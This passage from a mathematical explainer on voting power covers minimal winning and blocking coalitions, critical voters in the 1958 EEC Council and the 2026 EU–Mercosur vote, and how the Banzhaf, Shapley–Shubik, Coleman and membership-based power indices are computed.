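Under some rules, the same players can be described as vetoers or passers, depending on how the proposal is framed. If a jury can convict only unanimously, every juror is a vetoer when the proposal is to convict and a passer when it is to *not* convict. Valentiner and Volić use juries to make a similar point. They also state that a vetoer alone is a blocking coalition, but under their narrow definition of a blocking coalition this is false for a dictator, who can also win alone.

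Aziz gives an argument that proves the winning column for dummies. A player in a minimal winning coalition is critical there, so that player is not a dummy. Conversely, suppose a player i is critical in some winning coalition S. S contains a minimal winning coalition, which must include i, because otherwise S would still win after i left. So the dummies are exactly the players who appear in no minimal winning coalition. Proving the blocking column requires one more fact.

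### How swings pair up

Suppose everyone except i has decided how to vote, and i's vote will settle the result. If i votes yes, the yes side is a winning coalition S in which i is critical. If i votes no, the no side is

B = (N∖S) ∪ {i},

which consists of i and everyone outside S. It is a blocking coalition, and i is critical in it too.

The proof uses the complement of B, which is S without i. That coalition loses because i is critical in S, so B blocks. If i leaves B, the remaining players are N∖S. They do not block, because their complement, S, wins. So i is critical in B.

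Applying the same operation to B gives back S, because S consists of i and everyone outside B. Each player's swings in a game therefore pair up one to one with that player's swings in the dual game. Since each player has the same number of swings in both games, an index that counts only swings gives the same result for either.

In the 1958 Council, France, Germany and Italy are each critical in FGIB. France's swing in FGIB pairs with its swing in FNL, which can block because it has 7 votes and blocking takes 6. Without France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have only 3. Similarly, Germany's swing in FGIB pairs with its swing in GNL, and Italy's with its swing in INL.

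The pairing usually does not match a minimal winning coalition with a minimal blocking one. For example, France's swing in FGI pairs with its swing in FBNL, which is not minimal because France and Belgium can block without the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

The same players appear on both lists. A player is in some minimal winning coalition exactly when that player is critical in some winning coalition. By the pairing, this happens exactly when the player is critical in some blocking coalition. The argument about dummies, applied to the dual game, shows that these are the players who belong to some minimal blocking coalition.

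### Luxembourg in 1958 and Malta today

Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the 1958 Council but belonged to none of the four minimal winning or nine minimal blocking coalitions, so it was a dummy whenever the Council voted on a Commission proposal. No other member was a dummy, and none was a vetoer or passer.

A dummy's vote is also useless to the other players. If Luxembourg had promised always to vote with Belgium, Belgium would have gained nothing, because adding Luxembourg to a coalition never changes whether it wins.

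Without a Commission proposal, Luxembourg was not a dummy, because a measure needed the support of at least four states and Luxembourg could be the fourth. If France, Germany and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, Luxembourg decided the result. Its swings in the winning coalition FGIL and the blocking coalition BNL are a pair, and in this case both coalitions are minimal.

No state is a dummy in the present EU Council under its standard rule. Even Malta, the least populous state, forms a minimal winning coalition with the 14 most populous states, because together they are 15 states with well over 65% of the population. No state is a passer, since none can pass a proposal alone, and no state is a vetoer, since the other 26 can pass a proposal without it.

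### Who could have changed a particular vote

A player who is not a dummy can change some results, but not necessarily the result of a given vote. To find who could have changed one alone, with everyone else voting the same way, use this rule:

- **If the proposal passed**, they are the yes voters who belong to every minimal winning coalition inside the yes side.
- **If the proposal failed**, they are the no voters who belong to every minimal blocking coalition inside the no side.

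Suppose a proposal passed, and let Y be the set of players who voted yes. A no voter could not have changed the result, because an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal. A yes voter i could have changed it exactly when Y without i loses. A coalition loses exactly when it contains no minimal winning coalition, so i could have changed the result exactly when every minimal winning coalition inside Y includes i.

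When a proposal fails, the no voters form a blocking coalition. A yes voter could not have changed the result by voting no. A no voter i could have changed it by voting yes exactly when the other no voters are not enough to block. This happens exactly when i belongs to every minimal blocking coalition inside the no side, because any group that can block contains a minimal blocking coalition.

The table applies the rule to four possible votes on a Commission proposal in the 1958 Council.

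| Yes | No | Result | Minimal coalitions inside the successful side | Could have changed the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGIB | NL | passes | FGI | F, G, I |
| FGIBN | L | passes | FGI, FGBN, FIBN, GIBN | nobody |
| FGL | IBN | fails | IB, IN | I |
| FBL | GIN | fails | GI, GN, IN | nobody |

In the third vote, the yes side has 9 votes and needs 12. Italy's 4 votes would be enough, but Belgium or the Netherlands alone could raise the total only to 11.

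A critical player who switches sides is still critical afterwards, because switching back would reverse the result again. The other critical players may change. Suppose Italy switches to no in the first vote. The proposal then fails with FGB in favour and INL against, and the only minimal blocking coalition within the no side is IN. Italy could still change the result, and now the Netherlands could too, but France and Germany no longer could.

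Under a weighted voting rule, you can find the players who could have changed the outcome without listing the coalitions inside the successful side. If a proposal passes, the surplus is the yes side's total weight minus the quota, and any yes voter whose weight is greater than the surplus could have defeated the proposal by voting no. If it fails, the shortfall is the quota minus the yes side's total weight, and any no voter whose weight is at least the shortfall could have passed it by voting yes.

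### The EU–Mercosur vote of January 2026

EU member states voted on whether to sign a trade and partnership agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. The deal includes Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. The Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2026) records that the Council adopted the decisions by written procedure on 9 January 2026. The summary includes a statement of opposition from Hungary but not how each state voted.

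That information comes from the press. Country Guide's *EU states back record South America trade deal after 25 years*, citing an EU diplomat and Poland's agriculture minister, reports that 21 states voted in favour, five voted against (Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland), and Belgium abstained. Romano (2026), in *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven*, gives the same breakdown.

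The Council of the EU was acting on a Commission proposal, so the standard thresholds of 15 states and 65% of the population applied. Belgium's abstention counted as a vote against, so six states were on the no side.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the official populations for 2026. The EU has 452,162,974 people, so the 65% threshold is 293,905,933. The 21 states in favour have 309,991,534, or 68.56% of the total. Romano gives 68.8%, but the difference does not affect the result below. The yes side therefore had six more states and 16,085,601 more people than it needed.

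No single state could have brought the yes side below 15 members. But any yes state with a population larger than the surplus could have defeated the agreement by voting no or abstaining. The "all but three" clause would not have prevented this, because more than three states were already on the no side. The table shows the six most populous states that voted yes.

| State | Population | Yes side's share without it | Result without it |
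|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83,502,300 | 50.09% | fails |
| Italy | 59,635,202 | 55.37% | fails |
| Spain | 49,093,546 | 57.70% | fails |
| Romania | 19,036,031 | 64.35% | fails |
| Netherlands | 18,191,086 | 64.53% | fails |
| Czechia | 10,921,096 | 66.14% | passes |

Germany, Italy, Spain, Romania and the Netherlands could each have changed the result alone. These five are the only states that belong to every minimal winning coalition inside the yes side. The other 16 were not critical, although some could have defeated the agreement together, such as any two of Czechia, Portugal, Sweden and Greece.

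Il Sole 24 Ore attributed the qualified majority to Italy's yes vote. Novinite's *EU Clears Historic Mercosur Deal, Reshaping Global Trade* explains that Italy had pushed for a delay in December and that its yes vote undermined France's attempt to build a blocking minority.

The population figures confirm that the agreement needed Italy, but it needed each of the other four states just as much. Even the Netherlands, with less than a third of Italy's population, could have stopped it. Italy probably attracted more attention because its vote had been in doubt. The rule for finding critical voters cannot show which of them was most likely to switch.

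If Italy had voted no, the agreement would have failed, with seven states on the no side. A blocking coalition among these seven needs at least four states and more than 35% of the population, or about 158.3 million people. There are five minimal ones:

- France, Italy and Poland with any one of Austria, Belgium, Hungary and Ireland (four coalitions)
- France, Italy, Austria, Belgium and Hungary

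The last of these coalitions has only about 634,000 more people than it needs to block. France and Italy are the only states in all five coalitions, so either could have let the agreement pass by voting yes. Poland could not have done so, despite its population of more than 37 million, because the last coalition could block without Poland's vote.

### Comparing two players

Many players are neither dummies nor vetoers, but one can often still compare them using the influence ranking that makes some blocking lists easy to compute. Player i is *at least as influential* as player j if replacing j with i never makes a winning coalition lose. Freixas and Kurz credit this comparison to John Isbell and a later generalisation to Michael Maschler and Bezalel Peleg.

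The definition covers all winning coalitions, but testing the minimal ones is enough. Player i is at least as influential as player j if every minimal winning coalition that contains j but not i still wins when i replaces j.

To see why this is enough, let S be any winning coalition that contains j but not i, and let T be S with j replaced by i. Let W be a minimal winning coalition inside S. If W does not contain j, then T contains W, so T wins. If W contains j, the test has shown that W with j replaced by i wins. T contains that coalition, so T wins.

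After one player replaces another, the new coalition wins if it contains a minimal winning coalition, even if it isn't on the list itself. Suppose four players have the minimal winning coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. To compare player 1 with player 3, replace 3 with 1 in {2, 3, 4}. This gives {1, 2, 4}, which wins because it contains {1, 2}, so player 1 is at least as influential as player 3. Replacing 1 with 3 in {1, 2} gives {2, 3}, which loses, so player 1 is strictly more influential.

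The same test ranks all six states in the 1958 Council:

- **France and Belgium:** Replacing Belgium with France in GIBN gives FGIN, which wins. Replacing France with Belgium in FGI gives GIB, which has 10 votes and loses. France is more influential.
- **France and Germany:** Replacing one with the other turns FIBN into GIBN or the reverse. Both win, so the two are equal, and Italy is equal to them by the same reasoning.
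- **Belgium and the Netherlands:** No set on the list contains one without the other, so there is nothing to test and they are equal.
- **Belgium and Luxembourg:** No set contains Luxembourg, so Belgium is at least as influential. Replacing Belgium with Luxembourg in FGBN leaves 11 votes, so Belgium is strictly more influential.

In any game, a vetoer or a passer is at least as influential as every other player, and every player is at least as influential as a dummy.

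The rule for amending the Canadian constitution shows how little this ranking can depend on size. The main procedure since 1982, as Freixas and Kurz describe it, requires approval from at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half of the population. In the 1960 population figures they use, Ontario had 34%, Quebec 29%, and the other eight provinces 37% together. Seven provinces could reach half the population if they included Ontario or Quebec, but not otherwise.

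Replacing British Columbia (9%) with Prince Edward Island (1%) therefore never made a winning coalition lose, and these two provinces had equal influence. Ontario and Quebec were also equal to each other, and each had more influence than any of the other eight provinces.

### The ranking in the dual game

Freixas and Kurz state that duality preserves this ranking. To prove it, suppose i is at least as influential as j, and let B be a blocking coalition that contains j but not i. Its complement C contains i but not j, and C is losing because B is blocking.

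Replacing j with i in B replaces i with j in C. If the new C won, it would still win after putting i back in place of j, but that gives the original C, which loses. So the new C also loses, and the new B blocks. The converse follows because the dual of the dual is the original game.

You can therefore run the comparison on whichever list is shorter, or on both as a check. For France and Belgium, the pairs with Belgium but not France are GB and IB. Replacing Belgium with France gives FG and FI, which both block. But replacing France with Belgium in FN gives BN, which does not block, so France is again more influential.

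### A shortcut, and players who cannot be ranked

Aziz shows that if every two players in a game can be ranked, the ranking can be found without replacing anyone, by counting how many minimal winning coalitions of each size each player belongs to. The more influential of two players is the one with the higher count at the smallest size where their counts differ. Players with the same counts at every size are equally influential.

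In the 1958 Council, France belongs to three minimal winning coalitions, one with three members and two with four. Belgium also belongs to three, but all of them have four members. France is more influential because one of its coalitions is smaller.

This shortcut can mislead when some players cannot be ranked. Aziz gives an example with four players, where a proposal must pass under both [10; 10, 9, 1, 0] and [10; 9, 10, 0, 1]. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}.

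Replacing player 1 with player 2 in the winning coalition {1, 4} gives {2, 4}, which loses, so player 2 is not at least as influential as player 1. Replacing player 2 with player 1 in the winning coalition {2, 3} gives {1, 3}, which also loses, so player 1 is not at least as influential as player 2. Using the shortcut, we would wrongly conclude that they are equally influential, because each belongs to two two-member coalitions.

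No smaller example exists, since Aziz proves that all players can be ranked in games with three or fewer players. For larger games, an algorithm by Kazuhisa Makino can use the winning list to check whether all players can be ranked, in time proportional to the list's length times the number of players. If the input is instead several sets of weights and quotas that a proposal must satisfy together, the check is NP-hard.

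A power index can still give equal scores to players who cannot be ranked. In Aziz's example, swapping player 1 with player 2 and player 3 with player 4 leaves the list of minimal winning coalitions unchanged. Any index that does not depend on the players' names therefore gives players 1 and 2 the same score.

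## How to compute power indices from the two lists

The influence ranking shows that France had more power than Belgium in the 1958 Council, but not how much more. A *power index* measures each player's power as a number. The two best-known indices, Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik, both add up a player's swings but weight them differently. You can calculate either index from the minimal winning list or the minimal blocking list and get the same result.

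### The Banzhaf index

A player's *Banzhaf score* is its number of swings. France has 10. Six are in coalitions that contain FGI but not both Belgium and the Netherlands, and the other four are in FGBN and FIBN, each with or without Luxembourg.

Dividing the score by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other players can vote, gives the *absolute Banzhaf index*. This is the probability that the player's vote decides the result if every other player independently votes yes or no with equal probability. For France it is 10/32, or about 31%. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*).

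The index assumes, unrealistically, that governments vote by tossing coins. This leaves out everything except the voting rule, so the index measures what the rule allows and does not predict how anyone will vote.

Under the same assumption, the probability that a player's vote matches the result is 1/2 plus half the absolute index. For France this is 21/32, or about 66%. Luxembourg never affects the result, yet its vote matches the result exactly 50% of the time, so being on the successful side is not evidence of power.

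A player's *normalised Banzhaf index* is its score divided by the total for all players. The six states have 42 swings between them, so France's share is 10/42, or about 24%. Shares are convenient for comparing players under one rule, but Napel warns that a normalised index can no longer be read as a probability. Normalising can also hide large differences between rules. In a committee of ten equal members, everyone's share is 1/10 whether a proposal needs six votes or all ten, but each member's absolute index is 126/512 under the six-vote rule and 1/512 under unanimity.

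### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954. Suppose the players join a coalition one at a time. The *pivotal* player is the one who turns it from losing to winning. A player's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the probability that the player is pivotal when all n! orders are equally likely.

For example, if the order is Luxembourg, France, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, the running totals are 1, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The Netherlands is pivotal because it takes the total past 12. France is pivotal in 168 of the 720 possible orders, so its index is 168/720 = 7/30. Every order has exactly one pivotal player, so the indices add up to 1.

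The index can also be written in terms of swings. A player who is critical in a coalition of s members is pivotal when the other s − 1 members come first and the remaining n − s players come afterwards. Each such swing therefore contributes

(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

With six players, this is 1/60 for coalitions of three or four members and 1/30 for coalitions of five. Belgium has three swings in coalitions of four and three in coalitions of five, so its index is 3/60 + 3/30 = 3/20.

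### Formulas that use only the minimal winning list

Kirsch and Langner found formulas for both indices that do not require listing every winning coalition. To use them for player i:

1. Take every possible selection of one or more sets from the minimal winning list, and form the union of each selection.
2. Ignore any selection whose union does not contain i.
3. For each remaining selection, let u be the number of players in the union. The term is 2ⁿ⁻ᵘ for the Banzhaf score and 1/u for the Shapley–Shubik index.
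4. Add the term if the selection has an odd number of sets, and subtract it if the number is even.

If r is the number of sets in a selection, the formulas are

Banzhaf score of i = Σ (−1)ʳ⁻¹ 2ⁿ⁻ᵘ

Shapley–Shubik index of i = Σ (−1)ʳ⁻¹ / u

where both sums run over the selections whose union contains i.

Lange and Kóczy, in *Power indices expressed in terms of minimal winning coalitions*, give a shorter derivation than the original. It starts with a *unanimity rule*, under which a proposal passes exactly when all u members of a particular group U support it. Each member is critical whenever the whole group votes yes. The other n − u players can vote in any way, so each member has 2ⁿ⁻ᵘ swings. In a random order, the last member of U is pivotal, so each member is pivotal with probability 1/u. The values 2ⁿ⁻ᵘ and 1/u are the terms in the formulas.

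The next step is to write any game as a combination of unanimity rules. Take a coalition S that contains k of the minimal winning coalitions. S contains the union of a selection exactly when every set in the selection is one of these k. Counting such selections, with a plus sign for odd numbers of sets and a minus sign for even numbers, gives

k − C(k, 2) + C(k, 3) − …

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j sets from k. By the binomial theorem, this equals 1 − (1 − 1)ᵏ = 1 if k is at least 1. If k is 0, there is nothing to count and the total is 0. The total is therefore 1 when S wins and 0 when it loses, so adding and subtracting the unanimity rules for all the unions gives back the original game.

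Both indices are weighted sums of v(S) − v(S∖{i}), the difference that player i makes to a coalition S. The weights do not depend on the game, so adding and subtracting the index values for the unanimity rules gives the index for the original game.

### France in the 1958 Council

The list FGI, FGBN, FIBN, GIBN has four sets, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 selections. Any two of the sets have the union FGIBN, so every selection of two or more sets has a union of size 5. GIBN by itself is the only selection whose union leaves out France.

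| Sets selected | Unions that contain France | Banzhaf terms | Shapley–Shubik terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | FGI, FGBN, FIBN | 8 + 4 + 4 | 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 |
| Two | FGIBN, six times | −6 × 2 | −6/5 |
| Three | FGIBN, four times | +4 × 2 | +4/5 |
| Four | FGIBN, once | −2 | −1/5 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **7/30** |

The single sets that contain Belgium are the three with four members. Its Banzhaf score is 3 × 4 − 12 + 8 − 2 = 6, and its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/4 − 6/5 + 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/20. No union contains Luxembourg, so both of its values are 0.

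| State | Votes | Banzhaf score | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 | 31.3% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6 | 18.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

France had twice as many votes as Belgium, but only about 1.67 times as much power by the Banzhaf index and 1.56 times as much by the Shapley–Shubik index.

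### Merging repeated unions

FGIBN appears eleven times in the calculation, with a net effect of −6 + 4 − 1 = −3. Lange and Kóczy show how to find such net numbers without going through the selections. Write down each distinct union once and work from the smallest to the largest:

- A minimal winning coalition gets the number 1.
- Any other union gets 1 minus the sum of the numbers for all the distinct unions strictly inside it.

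FGIBN contains all four minimal winning coalitions, so its number is 1 − 4 = −3, and France's score is 8 + 4 + 4 − 3 × 2 = 10. The economist John Harsanyi introduced these numbers, called *dividends*, for cooperative games in general.

Merging helps most when many players have equal weights. Lange and Kóczy use the game [10; 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], which has 21 minimal winning coalitions and therefore more than two million selections. There are only 11 kinds of union, such as "both 4s and three of the 1s". The Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/7 for each player with weight 4, 5/42 for the player with weight 2, and 13/210 for each of the others.

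### When to use another method

A list of m sets has 2ᵐ − 1 selections, so the basic formulas are practical only for short lists. The Security Council's 210 minimal winning coalitions give about 1.6 × 10⁶³ selections. The eight-player game above has two million selections but only 256 coalitions, so checking every coalition is far quicker. Kirsch and Langner expect their approach to be slower than existing methods for more complex systems. They intended it mainly for working out which distributions of power are possible with a given number of voters.

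The formulas work best when there are many players but few minimal winning coalitions. In another of Lange and Kóczy's examples, player 1 has a veto, and the three minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3} and two others that each leave out two players. With 100 players there are about 10³⁰ coalitions, but only seven ways to select one or more of the minimal winning ones. The Shapley–Shubik index is about 33.4% for player 1 and 32.3% each for players 2 and 3, which leaves about 2% for the other 97 combined.

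No method is likely to be fast for every list. Aziz proves that computing Banzhaf scores from the minimal winning list is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP.

The proof uses games in which every minimal winning coalition is a pair. If each pair is an edge of a graph, the blocking coalitions are the graph's vertex covers, the sets of vertices that touch every edge. Counting vertex covers is #P-complete. Adding the same new player to every pair turns this counting problem into one about Banzhaf scores, because the new player has one swing for each winning coalition in the old game. Aziz conjectured in 2008 that the Shapley–Shubik version was also #P-complete.

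Napel describes three alternatives:

- **Enumeration:** Check every coalition and record who is critical. A program can do this by counting from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 in binary and reading each digit as one player's vote.
- **Generating functions:** For a weighted game with whole-number weights, count the coalitions that have each possible total weight.
- **Monte Carlo approximation:** Draw random coalitions or random orders, and use the frequencies in the sample as estimates.

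To find France's Banzhaf score with a generating function, multiply one factor (1 + xʷ) for each other state, where w is the state's number of votes:

(1 + x⁴)² (1 + x²)² (1 + x)

In the expanded product, the coefficient of xᵗ is the number of coalitions of the other five states that have t votes. France is critical when it joins a coalition that has 8, 9, 10 or 11 votes. The coefficients for those totals are 3, 3, 2 and 2, which again add up to 10.

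### Semivalues, and why the two indices differ

Lange and Kóczy extend the formulas to all *semivalues*. A semivalue adds up a player's swings with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. Kurz (2014), in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, gives the condition the weights must meet: if pⱼ is the weight when j other players are in the coalition, then

Σ pⱼ C(n − 1, j) = 1, with j running from 0 to n − 1.

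For any semivalue, the term for a union of size u is each member's value under a unanimity rule for u players. The method does not work for indices that count only minimal winning coalitions, such as the Deegan–Packel and public good indices.

One family of semivalues shows how the two main indices are related. Suppose each of the other players votes yes with probability p, independently. Under a unanimity rule for u players, a member is critical when the other u − 1 all vote yes, so the term is pᵘ⁻¹. In the 1958 Council, the probability of being critical is therefore

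- p² + 2p³ − 3p⁴ for France
- 3p³ − 3p⁴ for Belgium.

Setting p = 1/2 gives the absolute Banzhaf indices, 5/16 for France and 3/16 for Belgium. If p is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging over it gives the Shapley–Shubik index. The average of pᵘ⁻¹ is 1/u, so the index is 1/3 + 2/4 − 3/5 = 7/30 for France and 3/4 − 3/5 = 3/20 for Belgium.

The Shapley–Shubik index describes players who respond to something in common, such as the general appeal of a proposal. Kirsch and Langner therefore recommend it when a common belief influences all the players, and the Banzhaf index when players vote independently.

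If the influence ranking can compare two players, both indices put them in the same order. They may order other pairs differently. In Napel's eight-player example, a proposal must pass in two groups. In the first, any two of players 1 to 4 are enough. In the second, player 5 has two votes, players 6, 7 and 8 have one each, and three votes are enough. Player 1 has a higher Banzhaf score than player 6 (24 against 22) but a lower Shapley–Shubik index (about 9.3% against 10.5%).

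### The same values from the blocking list

Because swings pair up, each player has the same Banzhaf score in a game and its dual. If a player is critical in a winning coalition of s members, the paired blocking coalition consists of that player and everyone outside the winning coalition, so it has n − s + 1 members. Replacing s with n − s + 1 in (s − 1)! (n − s)! only swaps the two factors, so the paired swings also have equal weight in the Shapley–Shubik index. Kaniovski and Kurz state this result for both indices.

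One can therefore apply the formulas to the minimal blocking list instead. For the 1958 Council, there are 511 ways to select one or more of the nine blocking pairs, but these selections produce only 25 distinct unions. The table adds up the net numbers for the unions that contain France.

| Size of union | Sum of net numbers | Banzhaf terms | Shapley–Shubik terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 4/2 |
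| 3 | −11 | −11 × 8 = −88 | −11/3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10/4 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 × 2 = −6 | −3/5 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **7/30** |

The winning list is easier to use here because it is shorter, but in other games the blocking list is shorter. Calculating with both lists also provides a check, since different answers mean there is a mistake in one of the lists or in the arithmetic.

Not every semivalue has this property. If each of the other states votes yes with probability 0.9, France is critical about 30% of the time. In the dual game, joining a coalition means voting no, so under the same semivalue each of the other states votes *no* with probability 0.9, and France is critical only about 1.2% of the time.

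### Abe's theorem

Abe proves that with three or more players the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** The players' values add up to 1.
- **Equal treatment:** Interchangeable players have equal values.
- **Null player:** A dummy's value is 0.
- **Self-duality:** Each player has the same value in a game and its dual.
- **Veto-free transfer:** If neither of two games has a vetoer, a player's values in the two games have the same sum as the player's values in their "and" and "or" combinations.

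Pradeep Dubey had characterised the index in 1975 without self-duality, using transfer for all games.

The proof derives Kirsch and Langner's formula for the minimal winning list. Any game is the "or" of the unanimity rules for its minimal winning coalitions. If the game has no passer, self-duality and veto-free transfer together imply that its value expands into the same alternating sum over unions. The first three axioms imply that, in each unanimity rule, players outside the group get 0 and the u members split 1 equally, so each gets 1/u.

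The remaining case is a game with a passer. If the passer is a dictator, the dictator gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. Otherwise the game has no vetoer, so its dual has no passer. Both games have the same values by self-duality.

To show that self-duality is necessary, Abe considers the game in which player 1 and any one other player can pass a proposal. With four players, the Shapley–Shubik index is 3/4 for player 1 and 1/12 for each of the others. A new index could give all four players 1/4 in this game and agree with Shapley–Shubik in every other game. It would satisfy the other four axioms, because player 1 is a vetoer and so veto-free transfer does not apply. It would fail self-duality, because its values in the dual game are still 3/4 and 1/12.

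The absolute Banzhaf index satisfies every axiom in the theorem except efficiency, and the normalised index satisfies every axiom except veto-free transfer, so the theorem gives no reason to reject either version on grounds of duality. Choosing between Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik by these axioms means deciding whether power should always add up to 1 and whether veto-free transfer is a reasonable requirement.

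### Coleman's power to prevent and power to initiate

The sociologist James Coleman thought power should not have to add up to a fixed total. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), a RAND paper that became a book chapter in 1971, distinguishes the power to stop a decision from the power to bring one about. *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (Leech 2002) explains his reasoning. Shapley and Shubik treat voting as bargaining over a prize that the winners divide, but most collective decisions are about actions, such as passing a law, whose consequences nobody can divide. Coleman allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention where the winning candidate's supporters divide up the offices.

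Coleman defined two measures for each player:

power to prevent action = swings / number of winning coalitions

power to initiate action = swings / number of losing coalitions

If all coalitions are equally likely, a player's power to prevent action is the probability that the player could have defeated a proposal, given that it passed. The player's power to initiate action is the probability that the player could have passed a proposal, given that it failed. The 1958 Council had 14 winning and 50 losing coalitions, so France's power to prevent action was 10/14 (about 71%) and its power to initiate action was 10/50 (20%). Belgium's figures were 43% and 12%.

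A player's power to prevent action in a game equals their power to initiate action in its dual, and vice versa. The player has the same number of swings in both games, but the dual has as many winning coalitions as the original has losing ones, because a coalition blocks exactly when its complement loses.

The table shows France's power under the 1958 weights and four quotas. The games with quotas of 6 and 12 are duals, and the game with a quota of 9 is self-dual.

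| Quota | France's swings | Winning coalitions | Losing coalitions | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 14 | 20% | 71% |
| 9 | 14 | 32 | 32 | 44% | 44% |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 50 | 71% | 20% |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 63 | 100% | 1.6% |

Compared with a simple majority of 9 votes, the actual quota of 12 made France better at stopping proposals and worse at passing them. The absolute Banzhaf index combines the two effects, and Leech shows that it is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures, which for a quota of 12 is 2 / (14/10 + 50/10) = 5/16. Scaling either of Coleman's measures so that the players' values add up to 1 gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which no longer distinguishes between preventing and initiating. Leech suggests this is one reason researchers have made little use of Coleman's measures.

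The distinction mattered in the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund. The United States wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes, which would have given it a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that such a rule would make it correspondingly harder for the Americans to obtain changes they wanted. The Americans got their way, and the most important decisions now need 85% of the votes. Leech calculates that at this threshold the United States has complete power to prevent action, but that the five largest members otherwise have almost no power.

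Coleman also measured the *power of a collectivity to act*, the proportion of all coalitions that win. For the 1958 Council, it was 14/64, or about 22%. Coleman found that the UN Security Council's original rule had left it almost unable to act and that enlarging it reduced this power further. On a strict reading of the Charter, 57 of 2,048 coalitions (2.8%) could pass a resolution when the Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes. With fifteen members and nine votes, 848 of 32,768 (2.6%) can.

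## What counting memberships in each list does and does not measure

Calculating Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik values from a list of minimal winning coalitions takes some work. A much simpler measure of a player's power is the number of sets on the list that include the player, which is close to Luther Martin's 1788 measure. But memberships in this list don't pair up with memberships in the list of minimal blocking coalitions, as swings do, so a player can score high on one list and low on the other.

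### Two indices based on minimal winning coalitions

Manfred Holler's *public good index* is a player's share of all the memberships. If player i belongs to mᵢ minimal winning coalitions, the index is

mᵢ / Σ mⱼ, where the sum runs over all players j.

Kirsch and Langner call it the Holler–Packel index, after a 1983 article by Holler and Edward Packel.

The *Deegan–Packel index* also takes account of size. It gives every minimal winning coalition the same share of the total power and divides that share equally among the members. With m coalitions on the list, player i's index is

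(1/m) Σ 1/|W|, where the sum runs over the minimal winning coalitions W that contain i.

Deegan and Packel (1983), in *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils*, present the index as a model of how players behave. They assume that the winners divide a prize equally, so they have no reason to admit anyone they don't need. Packel and Deegan (1980), in *An axiomated family of power indices for simple n-person games*, allow some minimal winning coalitions to be more likely than others, and add a matching family of indices for minimal blocking coalitions.

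Holler instead treats the prize as a public good, such as a law that benefits everyone, so there is nothing to divide. Coalitions with unneeded members may well form, but Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, attribute them to luck, similar preferences or tradition rather than to power.

Under both indices, only a dictator can have more than half of the power. A player who cannot win alone shares every minimal winning coalition with at least one other member. A passer who is not a dictator can win alone, but belongs to none of the other minimal winning coalitions. Suppose a proposal needs player 1 and any one of 99 other players. Player 1's Shapley–Shubik index is 99%, but both membership indices are 50%. Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, suggests using such differences to choose an index. For example, one could ask whether the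 power of a company's largest shareholder really jumps from about half to everything or can take values in between.

### Both indices for the 1958 Council

France and Belgium each belong to three of the four minimal winning coalitions. France belongs to four of the nine blocking pairs, and Belgium belongs to three.

| State | Public good, winning list | Public good, blocking list | Deegan–Packel, winning list | Deegan–Packel, blocking list |
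|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 1/5 | 4/18 | 5/24 | 2/9 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 1/5 | 3/18 | 3/16 | 1/6 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public good index gives France and Belgium equal scores on the winning list, although France is strictly more influential. The Deegan–Packel index ranks France higher because France belongs to the only three-member coalition. The two indices agree on the blocking list because every set there has the same size, and France's lead over Belgium is larger than on the winning list.

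The tie comes from swings that the public good index leaves out. France has ten swings, three of them in minimal winning coalitions and seven in larger coalitions such as FGIB. Belgium has three of each kind. Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, reports a formula by Mika Widgrén that makes this exact: the normalised Banzhaf index is a weighted average of the public good index and a player's share of the other swings. In the 1958 Council, 15 of the 42 swings are in minimal winning coalitions, so France's normalised Banzhaf index is

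(15/42) × (3/15) + (27/42) × (7/27) = 10/42.

### When a lighter voter ranks higher

In some games the public good index gives a player with more votes a lower score than a player with fewer. The standard example is [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], with minimal winning coalitions 12, 134, 135, 145 and 2345. Player 2 belongs to two of these, but players 3, 4 and 5 belong to three each, so the index gives 2/15 to the player with 20 votes and 3/15 to each player with 15. The Deegan–Packel index also ranks player 2 lower, giving 9/60 to player 2 and 11/60 to each player with 15 votes.

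Felsenthal and Machover argued in 1998 that a reversal like this disqualifies an index. They reasoned that a heavier voter can do anything a lighter one can, so any measure that ranks the heavier voter lower is "pathological". Holler also had doubts when he first used the index, for the Finnish Parliament in 1978, but he has since defended it in two ways.

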